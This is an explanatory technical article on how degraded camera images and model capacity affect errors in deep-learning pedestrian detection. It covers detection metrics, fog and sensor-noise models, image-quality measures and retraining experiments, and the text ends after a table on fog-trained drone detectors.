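# How Image Quality and Model Capacity Affect Error in Deep-Learning Perception and Pedestrian Detection

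## The claim, and the terms needed to follow it

Many cars carry a forward-facing camera connected to a deep neural network, a program trained on example images to recognise objects. One of its jobs is to find pedestrians early enough for the car to brake. Suppose a person in dark clothes crosses an unlit road at night. In the camera's image, the person is perhaps sixty pixels tall and has almost the same brightness as the asphalt. The network processes the image within a fraction of a second and returns either a box around the person or nothing. The result depends partly on the image and partly on the network. A brighter, sharper image of the same scene would make the person easier to find, and a larger or better-trained network might find the person in the original image.

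Researchers have stated, as a general rule for self-driving cars, that error rises when images get worse and when models get weaker. Whether the rule holds depends first on what counts as an error, because a pedestrian detector can be wrong in several ways.

### From pixels to boxes

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) gives the standard form of a unit, which multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function φ, so that its output is f(x) = φ(w·x + b). The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image, so the network doesn't have to learn separate weights for each position. The four networks Dodge and Karam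 examined had between 7 million and 138 million adjustable numbers, called parameters.

Developers set those numbers by training. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes the training set as pairs of an image and its annotation, such as boxes that people have drawn around the objects. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the annotations, and an optimisation procedure changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. During inference, the trained network processes images that nobody has annotated. An inference error is a wrong output at that stage. Input data quality, which is separate from the quality of the training set, is how well an image processed during inference preserves what the task needs.

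In classification, the simplest task, the network assigns one label to each image. Its last layer usually applies a function called softmax, which turns the raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, with one number for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest number. One network gave a wrong label when it classified a Persian cat as a toy poodle after Dodge and Karam slightly blurred the photograph. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five with the highest numbers.

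A car needs the location of each person, so a single label for the whole scene is of little use. Object detection therefore produces a list in which each entry has a rectangular box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Willers and colleagues warn against reading a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of being right, because networks with softmax outputs tend to be overconfident and some common designs can return arbitrarily high scores for inputs far from their training data.

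Evaluators judge whether a predicted box is correct by comparing it with one drawn by a human annotator. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With an offset of 20 pixels, it drops to 0.33. Pedestrian benchmarks commonly require an IoU above 0.5, so the first prediction counts as a detection, while the second counts as both a missed person and a false alarm, even though the network responded to the person.

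### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

A miss, or false negative, is a pedestrian the detector fails to report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a detection where no pedestrian is present. Recall is the percentage of pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the percentage of its detections that are pedestrians.

Both depend on the confidence threshold, which someone has to choose. Detectors generate many weak candidate boxes, and developers discard those that score below the threshold. In an invented example, the same detector runs at two different thresholds on a test set of 200 images containing 100 pedestrians.

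| Threshold | Boxes kept | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 75 | 72 | 3 | 28 | 72% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 110 | 88 | 22 | 12 | 88% | 80% |

With the same network and images, lowering the threshold finds 16 more people but also produces 19 more false alarms. Saying that a detector "has 12 per cent error" therefore means little unless the reader knows the threshold and which kind of error the writer counted.

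The same trade-off appears in real road scenes. In *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), YOLOv5, a detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass, missed pedestrians at a threshold of 80 per cent but found them at 50 per cent. In another scene, the same change led Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, to report a false pedestrian with a score of 57 per cent. It had already reported another there with a score of 89 per cent, which is too high for any ordinary threshold to remove.

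*Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (Kees, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) treats a miss as more serious than a false detection at higher levels of automation. It argues that a miss can end with the car hitting an unprotected person, while needless braking risks a rear-end collision in which the bodywork protects the people inside. It also calls misses "silent" because a second sensor can check a detection that the camera network has made, but nothing prompts a check where the network has reported nothing. Where a human driver must still watch the road and brake, the paper treats misses as negligible for the safety assessment.

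### Scores that cover many thresholds

Researchers who compare detectors usually want one number that does not depend on a single score threshold, and the most common is mean average precision (mAP). *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes how to calculate it by ranking all predicted boxes from the highest score to the lowest and recording precision and recall at each step down the list. The area under the resulting curve is the average precision for one class of object, and the mean over all classes is the mAP. A perfect detector would have an mAP of 100 per cent. The label mAP@50 means that an IoU of 0.5 was enough for a match, while mAP@50:95 averages the result over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly placed boxes.

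*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports mAP values for five versions of a detector on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They range from 40.9 for the smallest version to 57.5 for the largest. mAP combines how well a detector finds objects, places boxes around them and ranks its detections across many object classes, so a value of 57.5 does not mean that the detector finds 57.5 per cent of the objects. A drop of five points could come from more misses, more false alarms or less accurate boxes.

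That is a drawback for a car, whose detector runs at one threshold at a time. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Oksuz and colleagues, who argue that developers should judge a deployed detector at its operating threshold, the one it will use on the road. They trained on one collection of driving images and tested on another, and at the chosen threshold their version of Faster R-CNN erred mostly by missing objects, which mAP alone would not have shown.

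Pedestrian researchers prefer the log-average miss rate. It replaces precision with the number of false alarms per image, and *SecMLOps* (2026) gives the practical reason: a driving system has an upper limit on the false alarms it can accept in each image. The miss rate is simply one minus recall. Evaluators fix nine levels of false alarms per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. For each level they lower the confidence threshold as far as that level allows and record the miss rate, m. The final score is the geometric mean of the nine values:

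LAMR = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

A lower score is better, unlike with mAP. The two thresholds in the invented example give 0.015 and 0.11 false alarms per image, so both lie within the range the score covers. Even the strict end of that range, 0.01 false alarms per image, is lenient for driving. At 30 images a second, it amounts to about one false alarm every three seconds, and a car could not brake for each of them.

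On EuroCity Persons, a benchmark of pedestrians in European street scenes, the best entry in the first results table that TU Delft publishes has a log-average miss rate of 4.2 per cent on the "reasonable" subset, which leaves out the hardest cases. It scores 9.5 per cent on small pedestrians and 21.6 per cent on partly hidden ones. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists ten detectors from 2018 to 2022 on another benchmark, CityPersons. They score between 8.7 and 11.0 per cent on that benchmark's reasonable subset, which includes only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible. On less visible people, the detectors with a reported score range from 32.6 to 53.3 per cent. Part of what makes a pedestrian hard to detect is therefore unrelated to the camera or the weather, so a fair test of image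 quality has to keep the people in the scene the same.

Feifel and colleagues object that the reasonable subset also leaves out some people standing directly in front of the car. They would rather count clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres separately, because they calculate that a car needs that distance for an emergency stop from 30 km/h. Willers and colleagues object that ordinary metrics give a pedestrian 500 metres away the same weight as one at the front bumper, although failing to detect the distant one creates no danger of a collision at 30 km/h.

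Safety engineers have separate terms for the steps between a bad image and an accident. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) follows the international standard ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs even though no part of the system has broken. On the dark road, the darkness is the triggering condition. It exposes a functional insufficiency, meaning a weakness already present in the network, and the result is an output insufficiency, in this case a miss. Hazardous behaviour follows only if the rest of the vehicle fails to compensate. The paper also describes risk as exposure multiplied by severity, whereas standard training gives every example equal weight. A model can therefore reduce its average error and still do badly on the rare cases that matter most.

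### The claim as Yang and colleagues wrote it

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons Learned from Accident of Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, put the rule about images and models into symbols. Their paper is a short letter, prompted by the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, and it proposes that cars send some of their images to a stronger network at a wireless base station. They write the inference error rate as

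ε = g(Q, D)

where Q is the quality of the input data, D is the strength of the trained model, and g is whatever function connects them to the error. They acknowledge that an exact formula for g is hard to obtain and say that their conclusions do not need one. What they assert is a trend: "good data quality and stronger DL model will have less inference error", with DL short for deep learning.

The error g falls when either Q or D rises and the other stays fixed. The claim doesn't specify the rate, so the error might climb steadily as images deteriorate, or stay flat over a wide range of quality and then rise sharply. The trend is enough for the letter's purpose, because sending an image to the stronger network makes sense if that network is less likely to misread it, whatever the exact figures.

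The letter's introduction is less careful, describing inference accuracy as "generally proportional to the input data quality". Strict proportionality would mean that halving the quality halves the accuracy, which nobody can check without an agreed scale for quality. The letter offers no measurements to support this, so the claim to evaluate is the trend, that accuracy tends to rise with quality.

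Even the trend must be defined more precisely before anyone can test it. The letter refers to an error rate without specifying whether it means wrong labels, misses or false alarms. Yang and colleagues explain that one could tabulate g by running a trained model on images of several quality levels and interpolating between the results, but they describe the recorded output as "accuracy (or confidence)". Accuracy and confidence are different, because a detector can give a real pedestrian a lower score and still detect the person if the score stays above the threshold, and it can also give a high score to a wrong detection.

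Yang and colleagues assume that the car runs a lighter network such as MobileNet or Inception and the base station a deeper one such as ResNet or ResNeXt, and they infer that the deeper one makes fewer errors. This leaves unclear whether D refers to a model's capacity or its strength. Capacity is how complex a function a network can represent, which depends on its size, depth, architecture and numerical precision. A weaker model is one that makes more errors than another on the same clean images, for whatever reason. If D means strength, stronger models make fewer errors on clean images by definition, and the only open question is whether they still do on bad ones. If D means capacity, the claim is that higher-capacity models make fewer errors, which could be false. In the EuroCity Persons results, two entries named YOLOv3, from different teams, have log-average miss rates of 9.7 and 69.9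 per cent on the reasonable subset. The architecture is nominally the same, so the gap must come largely from training or settings.

### The two studies cited for it

Yang and colleagues support the trend with two references. In one, Dodge and Karam degraded the input images of four already trained networks and found that accuracy fell sharply under blur and noise but much less under compression. This is relevant evidence about Q, but all four networks were classifiers that sorted ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories. The study therefore used no bounding boxes or road scenes and did not measure missed detections.

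The other reference, Sessions and Valtorta's 2006 conference paper *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Algorithms*, covers a different subject, Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of variables joined by arrows that represent dependence. In the paper's introductory example, arrows run from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet lawn". The PC algorithm learns such a diagram from a table of records. It first connects every variable to every other, then deletes the connections between variables that the records suggest are independent.

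Sessions and Valtorta tested what happens when some of those records are false. They generated 10,000 records at a time from a small textbook network about lung disease, with eight variables and eight arrows. A chosen share of the records came instead from a corrupted copy of the network in which every outcome was equally likely. They then counted the algorithm's extra, missing and reversed arrows.

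| Share of inaccurate training records | Wrong arrows |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 30% | 14 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 70% | 10 |
| 90% | 10 |

With 10 per cent bad records, the algorithm produced more than three times as many wrong arrows as before. On a larger network of 37 variables, the same share made the software run out of memory, and it finished only once the researchers had cut the share to 0.5 per cent. They explain that a few misleading records can make the algorithm keep a connection it should have deleted, and that a diagram with too many connections takes vastly longer to process. The number of wrong arrows did not keep rising with the share of bad records. With a roughly even mixture, the algorithm picked up arrows from both the true and the corrupted networks, and with mostly bad data it produced fewer arrows overall. Sessions and Valtorta stress that the lower counts at 70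 and 90 per cent do not mean that the diagrams had improved.

This is sound evidence that one learning algorithm is fragile when its training data are wrong. It involves no images or neural networks, and because it tests only one algorithm, it cannot compare a strong model with a weak one. The inaccuracies were in the training data, whereas Q in the letter describes the input a finished model receives in use. If the result bears on ε = g(Q, D) at all, it bears on D, because bad training data can produce a weaker model.

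The phrase "data quality" is easily misunderstood because it can refer to the data used to train a network or the data the network is later given. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) calls for high quality in both training and test data, but a reader who sees only that recommendation cannot tell which kind a particular finding is about. The distinction matters on the dark road because correcting the annotations in a training set may produce a better network for future cars, but it does not improve an image that a car's camera has already taken.

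Neither reference tests the whole rule on pedestrian detection. The rule may still be right, but its support has to come from elsewhere. Because a study may address only one part of the rule, it first has to be split into three questions. Does error rise as image quality falls, with the network held fixed? Does it rise as model capacity falls, with the images held fixed? And do the two effects compound, so that a poor image harms a weak model more than a strong one?

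The trend that Yang and colleagues assert covers the separate effects of image quality and model strength. It does not cover whether those effects compound, although the formula they chose for their simulations builds in an answer. Whether the effects compound also depends on how the increase in error is measured. Suppose a strong detector misses 5 of 100 pedestrians by day and 15 by night, and a weak one misses 10 by day and 30 by night. Darkness adds 20 misses for the weak detector and only 10 for the strong one, but it triples the misses of both. The effects therefore compound when measured by the number of added misses, but not when measured by the ratio of night misses to day misses.

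## What image quality means for a machine

Testing Yang and colleagues' rule requires a value for Q, the image quality. Engineers measure quality in several ways, and the same picture can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### From the street to the network

Light from a pedestrian passes through the air, the windscreen and the lens before it reaches the camera's sensor. The sensor's output then goes through several processing steps on its way to the network. The image can deteriorate at every stage.

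| Stage | Degradation | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Darkness | Little light arrives, so person and road look alike |
| Scene | Glare | A bright source washes out its surroundings |
| Scene | Fog | Distant objects fade towards the colour of the fog |
| Scene | Rain | Streaks cover parts of the view |
| Lens | Dirt, water drops | One area becomes dim or disappears |
| Lens | Defocus | Each point of light spreads into a disc |
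| Sensor | Noise | Pixel values vary at random |
| Sensor | Motion blur | Moving objects leave a smear |
| Sensor | Clipping | Very bright or dark areas turn plain white or black |
| Processing | Compression | Fine detail gives way to blocks |
| Processing | Downscaling | Each person covers fewer pixels |

Aher (2026), in *DRIVE-C*, imitated nearly all of these on ten short driving clips from Michigan, using twelve types of degradation at five severities.

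Fog affects an image in two ways. Its droplets scatter some of the pedestrian's light away from the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. The standard model has a term for each effect, and Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, used it to add fog to simulated driving scenes:

I(x) = J(x) · t(x) + A · (1 − t(x)), where t(x) = exp(−β · d(x))

J(x) is the brightness that pixel x would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t(x) is the share of the original light that gets through. That share shrinks exponentially with the distance d, and faster in thick fog, which has a larger β. If a person and the wall behind them are about equally far away, the difference in brightness between them shrinks by the same factor t. Panwar and colleagues define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast is left, which is ln(20)/β. Their densest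 fog has a β of 0.06 per metre, so visibility is 50 metres. A pedestrian 25 metres away in that fog keeps 22 per cent of their contrast. The model assumes that A is the same everywhere. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) points out that this generally holds only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly.

In the sensor, light releases electrons in each pixel, and the electronics turn their number into a pixel value. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, use the common additive model. With R for the recorded image, S for the clean signal and N for noise, it is:

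R = S + N, where N = N(shot) + N(read) + N(banding) + N(quantisation)

Shot noise arises because photons reach the sensor at random moments. A pixel that collects n electrons on average varies by about √n from one exposure to the next, which is about 3 per cent for 1,000 electrons and 32 per cent for 10. Read noise comes from the electronics, banding shifts whole rows of pixels together, and quantisation noise is rounding error. These three do not shrink as the light fades, so they matter most in the dark. In the usual model, noise averages to zero, but Mohammadi and colleagues explain that this fails in very low light. The camera subtracts a fixed value for black, and when it then amplifies the image a hundredfold, a small error in that value tints the dark areas.

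The darkness of an image can be measured physically by counting the electrons recorded at each pixel. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) darkened 500 brightly lit examples of people step by step, matching the camera's real noise at each level. Their detector found nobody once the average signal inside the box around a person fell below 3.5 electrons per pixel, although they did not raise the camera's amplification to compensate.

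A longer exposure collects more electrons but lengthens the blur of anything that moves. Aher filmed at night with exposures of about 1/40 of a second, during which a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers almost 4 centimetres. Clipping is worse than noise or blur because once a headlight saturates a group of pixels at their maximum value, no later step can recover the differences between them.

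The camera's processor then adjusts colour and brightness, removes noise and sharpens edges. Manufacturers have traditionally tuned these steps for human viewers, and *FreqAdapt* (2026) warns that errors and information loss can accumulate across them. Downscaling removes more detail. Aher recorded at 3840 by 2160 pixels and released the clips at 1280 by 720, so a person 60 pixels tall in the recording is 20 pixels tall in the published clip. The "clean" clips in such a test have therefore already lost detail.

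### Three meanings of quality

Image quality can mean how good an image looks to people, how much of the information needed for the task it contains, or how closely it resembles the network's training images. Researchers have been measuring appearance the longest. Full-reference measures compare an image with a clean original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the average difference between the two images' pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Higher scores are better for both.

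A car has no clean reference image of the street ahead, so it would need a no-reference measure, which works from the image alone. *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) presents a classic one, BRISQUE, which is based on the statistics of natural photographs. Distortions change these statistics, and BRISQUE uses the changes to estimate how much "naturalness" an image has lost.

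Good looks do not guarantee good detection. Panwar and colleagues trained a detector on clear simulated images and then gave it foggy ones, with or without software that removes fog. One program was the dark channel prior, a formula from 2009 with no trained parameters. Another was DehazeFormer-S, a neural network that they had tuned on matching pairs of clear and foggy images. In light fog, the results were:

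| Image given to the detector | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog left in | 14.0 | 0.746 | 56.1 |
| Dark channel prior | 13.0 | 0.648 | 62.7 |
| DehazeFormer-S, tuned | 26.4 | 0.890 | 60.9 |

The neural network restored the clear scene far more faithfully, but the detector did slightly better with the old formula. The formula's output scored lower than the untreated foggy images on both quality measures, PSNR and SSIM. The detector also did better with the formula in dense fog, and equally well with either method in moderate fog. Panwar and colleagues suggest that the formula exaggerates contrast and edges, which help a detector find vehicles, whereas PSNR and SSIM are higher when texture and colour are accurate. Their scenes contain no labelled pedestrians, so the ranking might differ for pedestrian detection.

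Enhancing an image can even make detection less accurate. In *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026), an enhancement network with leading PSNR and SSIM scores on low-light benchmarks lowered a detector's mAP in simulated fog from 54.4 to 45.2.

Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, examined the mismatch on a much larger scale. They made 250 degraded versions of each of 10,000 photographs and recorded how 75 networks responded across three tasks. For detection, an image's score depended on how well the detectors' outputs matched both the human annotations and their own outputs on the undamaged photograph. Seven measures of quality for human viewers had rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.53 with this score, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. A network trained to predict the score reached 0.81. They also split the detectors at random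 into a large and a small group, and the two groups' scores had an average correlation of 0.96. This suggests that detectors, at least when averaged in groups, largely agree on which images are bad.

But such a score is awkward for testing Yang and colleagues' rule, because if Q measures how well detectors perform, error rises as Q falls by definition. A physical setting, such as β or the number of electrons per pixel, avoids this circularity but covers only one type of degradation.

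How closely a picture resembles the training images depends on what the network was trained on as well as on the picture. Panwar and colleagues trained one copy of their detector on clear images and another on light fog. On the same untreated foggy images, the first scored 56.1 and the second scored 69.3, so the information behind the higher score must already have been in the images. If Q means resemblance to the training images, retraining a network changes both Q and D, and an experimenter can no longer vary one while holding the other fixed.

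### Grading the camera

Carmakers also want to compare cameras before connecting them to a neural network. The engineering association IEEE began work on a common standard in 2016 as project P2020. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *P2020* page, the industry had no consistent way to measure image quality for human viewers or computer vision. The resulting standard, IEEE 2020-2024, appeared in March 2025, and IEEE (2025) describes it as a suite of test methods for automotive cameras.

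Imatest's *IEEE 2020*, a summary of the standard by a camera-testing company that helped write it, lists seven performance indicators, including flare, noise and geometric calibration. Dynamic range is the span between the darkest and brightest things a camera can record at once, and spatial frequency response is how much contrast survives in fine detail. Flicker matters because many LED lamps pulse too fast for the eye to notice, so a short exposure can record a lit traffic light as dark. The remaining indicators concern contrast and are the closest to what a detector needs. One, contrast transfer accuracy, measures whether the camera reproduces an object's contrast correctly. According to Image Engineering, another testing company, this metric is new and meant for driver assistance, while some of the others come from older imaging standards.

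These tests rate a camera, so a car cannot use them to judge whether the frame it has just taken is usable. A good rating may not predict a network's performance either. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) examined a common measure of sharpness, the contrast that remains in a pattern of stripes repeating every four pixels. This value tracked how well a network labelled road scenes when the windscreen caused mild distortion, but not under the strong distortion that the paper considers typical of cars. Contrast normally falls steadily as stripes get finer, but a badly distorting windscreen can make it drop and then recover, so the contrast at one stripe width is a poor guide to the contrast at others. A measure based on the area under the whole curve of contrast against stripe fineness was more reliable.

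### Likelihood as a measure of quality

Kees and colleagues judge each frame by comparing it with the detector's training images. They first reduce the image x to a list of twelve numbers, Φ(x). Brightness, contrast, skewness and the shares of overexposed and underexposed pixels describe how light and dark the image is. Colourfulness and saturation describe its colours, while sharpness, energy and spectral centre describe its fine detail. The last two are a signal-to-noise ratio and a value labelled PSNR, which they calculate as the logarithm of the mean image value, without a clean original for comparison.

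A normalizing flow then estimates how common such a list is among the training images. It is a neural network, η, that can run in both directions, and training teaches it to turn the lists into points that follow a twelve-dimensional bell curve. The score of an image is its log-likelihood:

L(x) = log |det ∇η(Φ(x))| − ½ ‖η(Φ(x))‖² − (d/2) log 2π, with d = 12

The first term corrects for the way the flow stretches or squeezes the space of lists. The second lowers the score of an image whose point lies far from the centre of the bell curve, and the third is a constant. L is the logarithm of a density and can be well above zero, so an image's score is meaningful only when compared with those of other images. Kees and colleagues fitted the flow to BDD100K, a collection of driving images from the United States, where the median score was roughly 33. They call an image good if its score is similar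 to those of the training images, because they expect neural networks to perform well on inputs like those they were trained on and badly on others.

They tested the score by degrading five randomly chosen images at ten intensities:

- For darkness, they multiplied all pixel values by a factor.
- For noise, they added random values from a bell curve.
- For blur, they applied a Gaussian filter.
- For dirt, they drew semi-transparent circles of random size.
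- For lens flare, they laid circles of decreasing intensity over the image.
- For a faulty rolling shutter, they shifted each row of pixels sideways.

The score responded to all six, though at very different rates. The test used only five images, and it measured how unusual the damaged images had become without counting missed pedestrians, so an equal drop in L for dirt and for blur need not mean equal danger. In a separate test, a detector with a fixed threshold tended to miss more people in low-scoring images, and Kees and colleagues use the score to lower the threshold for such images.

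Kees and colleagues also replaced the twelve properties with internal features from ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network. The flow could then no longer reliably detect any of the six degradations. They argue that such features represent what an image shows but not small changes in how it looks, and conclude that the features are unsuitable for judging quality.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, provide a larger check, using photographs from COCO. They report the chance that a measure rates a random degraded image as more abnormal than a random clean one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Flows fitted to ResNet features scored near 50 per cent for the mildest degradations and at most 74 per cent for the severest. Six existing measures of how good an image looks to people did little better, at 52 to 58 per cent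 for the mildest and 60 to 73 per cent for the severest. But when Becker and colleagues trained a small additional network on features from the detector YOLOv10 to tell degradations apart, it scored 89 per cent for the mildest and 97 per cent for the severest. Internal features can therefore reveal a degraded image after suitable training, and Kees and colleagues' conclusion is too broad. The method did less well on real weather, scoring 77 per cent for dense fog in one collection of road images when its training included no artificial weather.

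### When a good score misleads

Kees and colleagues also compared 100 images from each of three sources. New images from BDD100K scored high, as expected. European road images varied more, but many resembled the American images in BDD100K. Images from CARLA, a driving simulator, hardly overlapped with BDD100K. A simulated frame can be sharp and show every pedestrian clearly, so a low score does not mean that information was lost. Making such a frame clearer would not raise its score, but the score may still be a useful warning if the detector was not trained on simulated images.

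The opposite mistake is more dangerous. BDD100K includes driving at different times of day, so a dark frame can be typical of the dataset. The person in dark clothes on the unlit road may be almost invisible in an image whose brightness, contrast and sharpness are normal for night driving.

An image can also have good overall quality but poor quality in the area around a pedestrian. In a bright frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, a pedestrian in shadow might cover 60 by 25 pixels, or 0.16 per cent of the area. Turning those pixels black would lower the average brightness by at most 0.16 per cent of the full scale. Wang and colleagues found that performance fell quickly when they damaged the objects in a picture and only gradually when they damaged the background. Kees and colleagues acknowledge that local quality may matter more than global quality for pedestrians, and they propose applying their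 method to bounding boxes. However, a missed pedestrian has no box, so a car would have to score every part of the road ahead.

Reflective clothing also affects human and machine vision differently. According to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reflective strips on the arms and legs help drivers recognise a person by the way the strips move. But in the tests reported in its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), two of three cars did not slow at all for a dummy wearing the strips. The institute does not know why. A single frame contains no movement, however bright the strips are in it.

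## Why a degraded image raises error

Fog can make a detector miss a person in two ways. It may hide the person so completely that no detector could find them in the image. Or the image may still contain enough information to find the person, but the network can't use it because it was trained on clear images. Retraining on foggy images can fix only the second problem.

### The lowest possible error

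The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could reach with the information in its input. A classifier reaches it by always choosing the most probable answer given that input. This requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for road scenes, so real networks have a higher error.

Degradation cannot lower this floor. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) gives a short proof, which for images runs as follows:

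1. Take the best possible rule for degraded images, and let e be its error.
2. Given a clean image, first degrade it by the same process, random noise included, and then apply that rule.
3. The images produced this way are statistically identical to the original degraded ones, so the error is again e.
4. Degrading first and then deciding is one way to classify clean images. The best way must have an error of e or less.

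Random noise in the degradation gives no advantage, because a randomised decision cannot beat the best fixed rule on average. The proof holds for any loss function, so it still applies if a carmaker counts a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. But it assumes that the degradation depends only on the original image. If dirt on the lens were more common when people were on the road, the dirt would be evidence that a pedestrian was present.

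*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents a more general result that David Blackwell proved in 1951. If one signal is a garbled copy of another, anyone who has the original can decide at least as well in every task as someone who has the copy. The converse also holds, so if neither of two images could have come from the other by garbling, each is better for some task. A sharp, dark image and a bright, blurred one may well be such a pair, in which case no single number Q can rank them for every task.

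The lowest achievable error is easy to calculate in a simple example where the image is a single number, x. Scenes with a person give x = +1 on average, empty scenes give −1, and the two are equally common. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to both. The best rule is to report a person whenever x is above zero. This rule is wrong when the noise pushes x across zero, which happens with probability Φ(−1/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

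| Noise, σ | Best possible error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 30.9% |

Adding more independent noise to an input with σ = 0.5 produces one with σ = 1, so the second is a degraded version of the first. At σ = 1, no amount of training would get a classifier's error below 15.9 per cent.

### When the network is out of date

The proof concerns the best possible classifier, and its result may not hold for a given network. If a fault brightens every image equally, adding 1 to every input while the noise stays at 0.5, scenes with a person average +2 and empty scenes average 0. The old rule still finds almost everyone, but it mistakes half of the empty scenes for scenes with a person because they now lie above zero, so its error rate is 25 per cent. Subtracting 1 instead would give the same error rate, because the rule would miss half of all people.

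Retraining moves the threshold from 0 to +1 and brings the error back to 2.3 per cent. The shift destroyed no information because it is exactly reversible. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) proves that any reversible transformation leaves the Bayes error unchanged.

A network trained on degraded images can make more errors on better ones. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification*, trained a network on photographs with strong motion blur. It correctly classified 59.0 per cent of equally blurred test images, but only 44.5 per cent of the sharp originals.

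### What retraining recovers

Experimenters can separate the two causes by retraining the network. If a network trained on degraded images does well on them, the information it needed was still there. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) is an early example of this method. Networks trained only on sharp photographs lost much of their accuracy on blurred ones, but regained much of it after further training on both sharp and blurred photographs.

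Pei and colleagues extended the comparison to four degradations. They applied each at six strengths to Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,000 photographs in 257 categories, and trained a separate copy of VGGNet-16, a network with 16 layers, for each strength. On clear images, the network trained on clear images was right 81.0 per cent of the time. At the strongest level of each degradation, the accuracies were:

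| Degradation | Trained on clear images | Trained on the same degradation | Points regained | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 33.0% | 67.8% | 34.8 | 13.2 |
| Underwater blur | 40.3% | 74.9% | 34.6 | 6.1 |
| Motion blur | 11.2% | 59.0% | 47.8 | 22.0 |
| Fish-eye distortion | 5.1% | 62.7% | 57.6 | 18.3 |

In all four cases, retraining recovered more than two thirds of the lost accuracy, so most of the loss came from mismatch. Fish-eye distortion is the closest to the shift in the example, since it mainly moves pixels to new positions. It had the lowest accuracy before retraining and gained the most from it.

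The points still missing after retraining do not measure how much information the images lost, because the network may also fall short of what its images allow. When Pei and colleagues trained on clear images and all six haze levels together, accuracy in the thickest haze rose from 67.8 to 69.2 per cent, so the network trained on that haze alone had not reached the lowest error those images allow. The unrecovered loss also depends on the network, even though the information in the images is the same for every network. AlexNet, which has only eight layers, still missed 19.6 points in haze after retraining.

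Results with real haze were similar. On internet photographs in 20 categories, the network trained on clear images had an accuracy of 98.0 per cent for clear photographs and 62.3 per cent for hazy ones. Training on hazy photographs raised the accuracy for hazy ones to 81.2 per cent. However, the clear and hazy photographs showed different scenes, so haze may not explain the whole difference.

### Fog training for a drone detector

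Detection is closer to a car's task than classification is. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested a detector for drones in the sky. They trained two versions of YOLOv5m, a network with about 21 million parameters, one on clear video frames and the other on an equal mixture of clear and artificially foggy frames. All other settings were the same. They tested both versions on 91 separate video sequences, in clear air and at ten fog levels (0 to 9).

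The scores below are mAP@50:95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small drones are those less than 50 pixels across, measured as the square root of the bounding box's area.

| Condition | Small drones, clear training | Small drones, fog training | All drones, clear training | All drones, fog training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.528 | 0.448 | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Fog level 0 | 0.251 | 0.415 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
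| Fog level 4 | 0.070 | 0.300 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| Fog level 9 | 0.021 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

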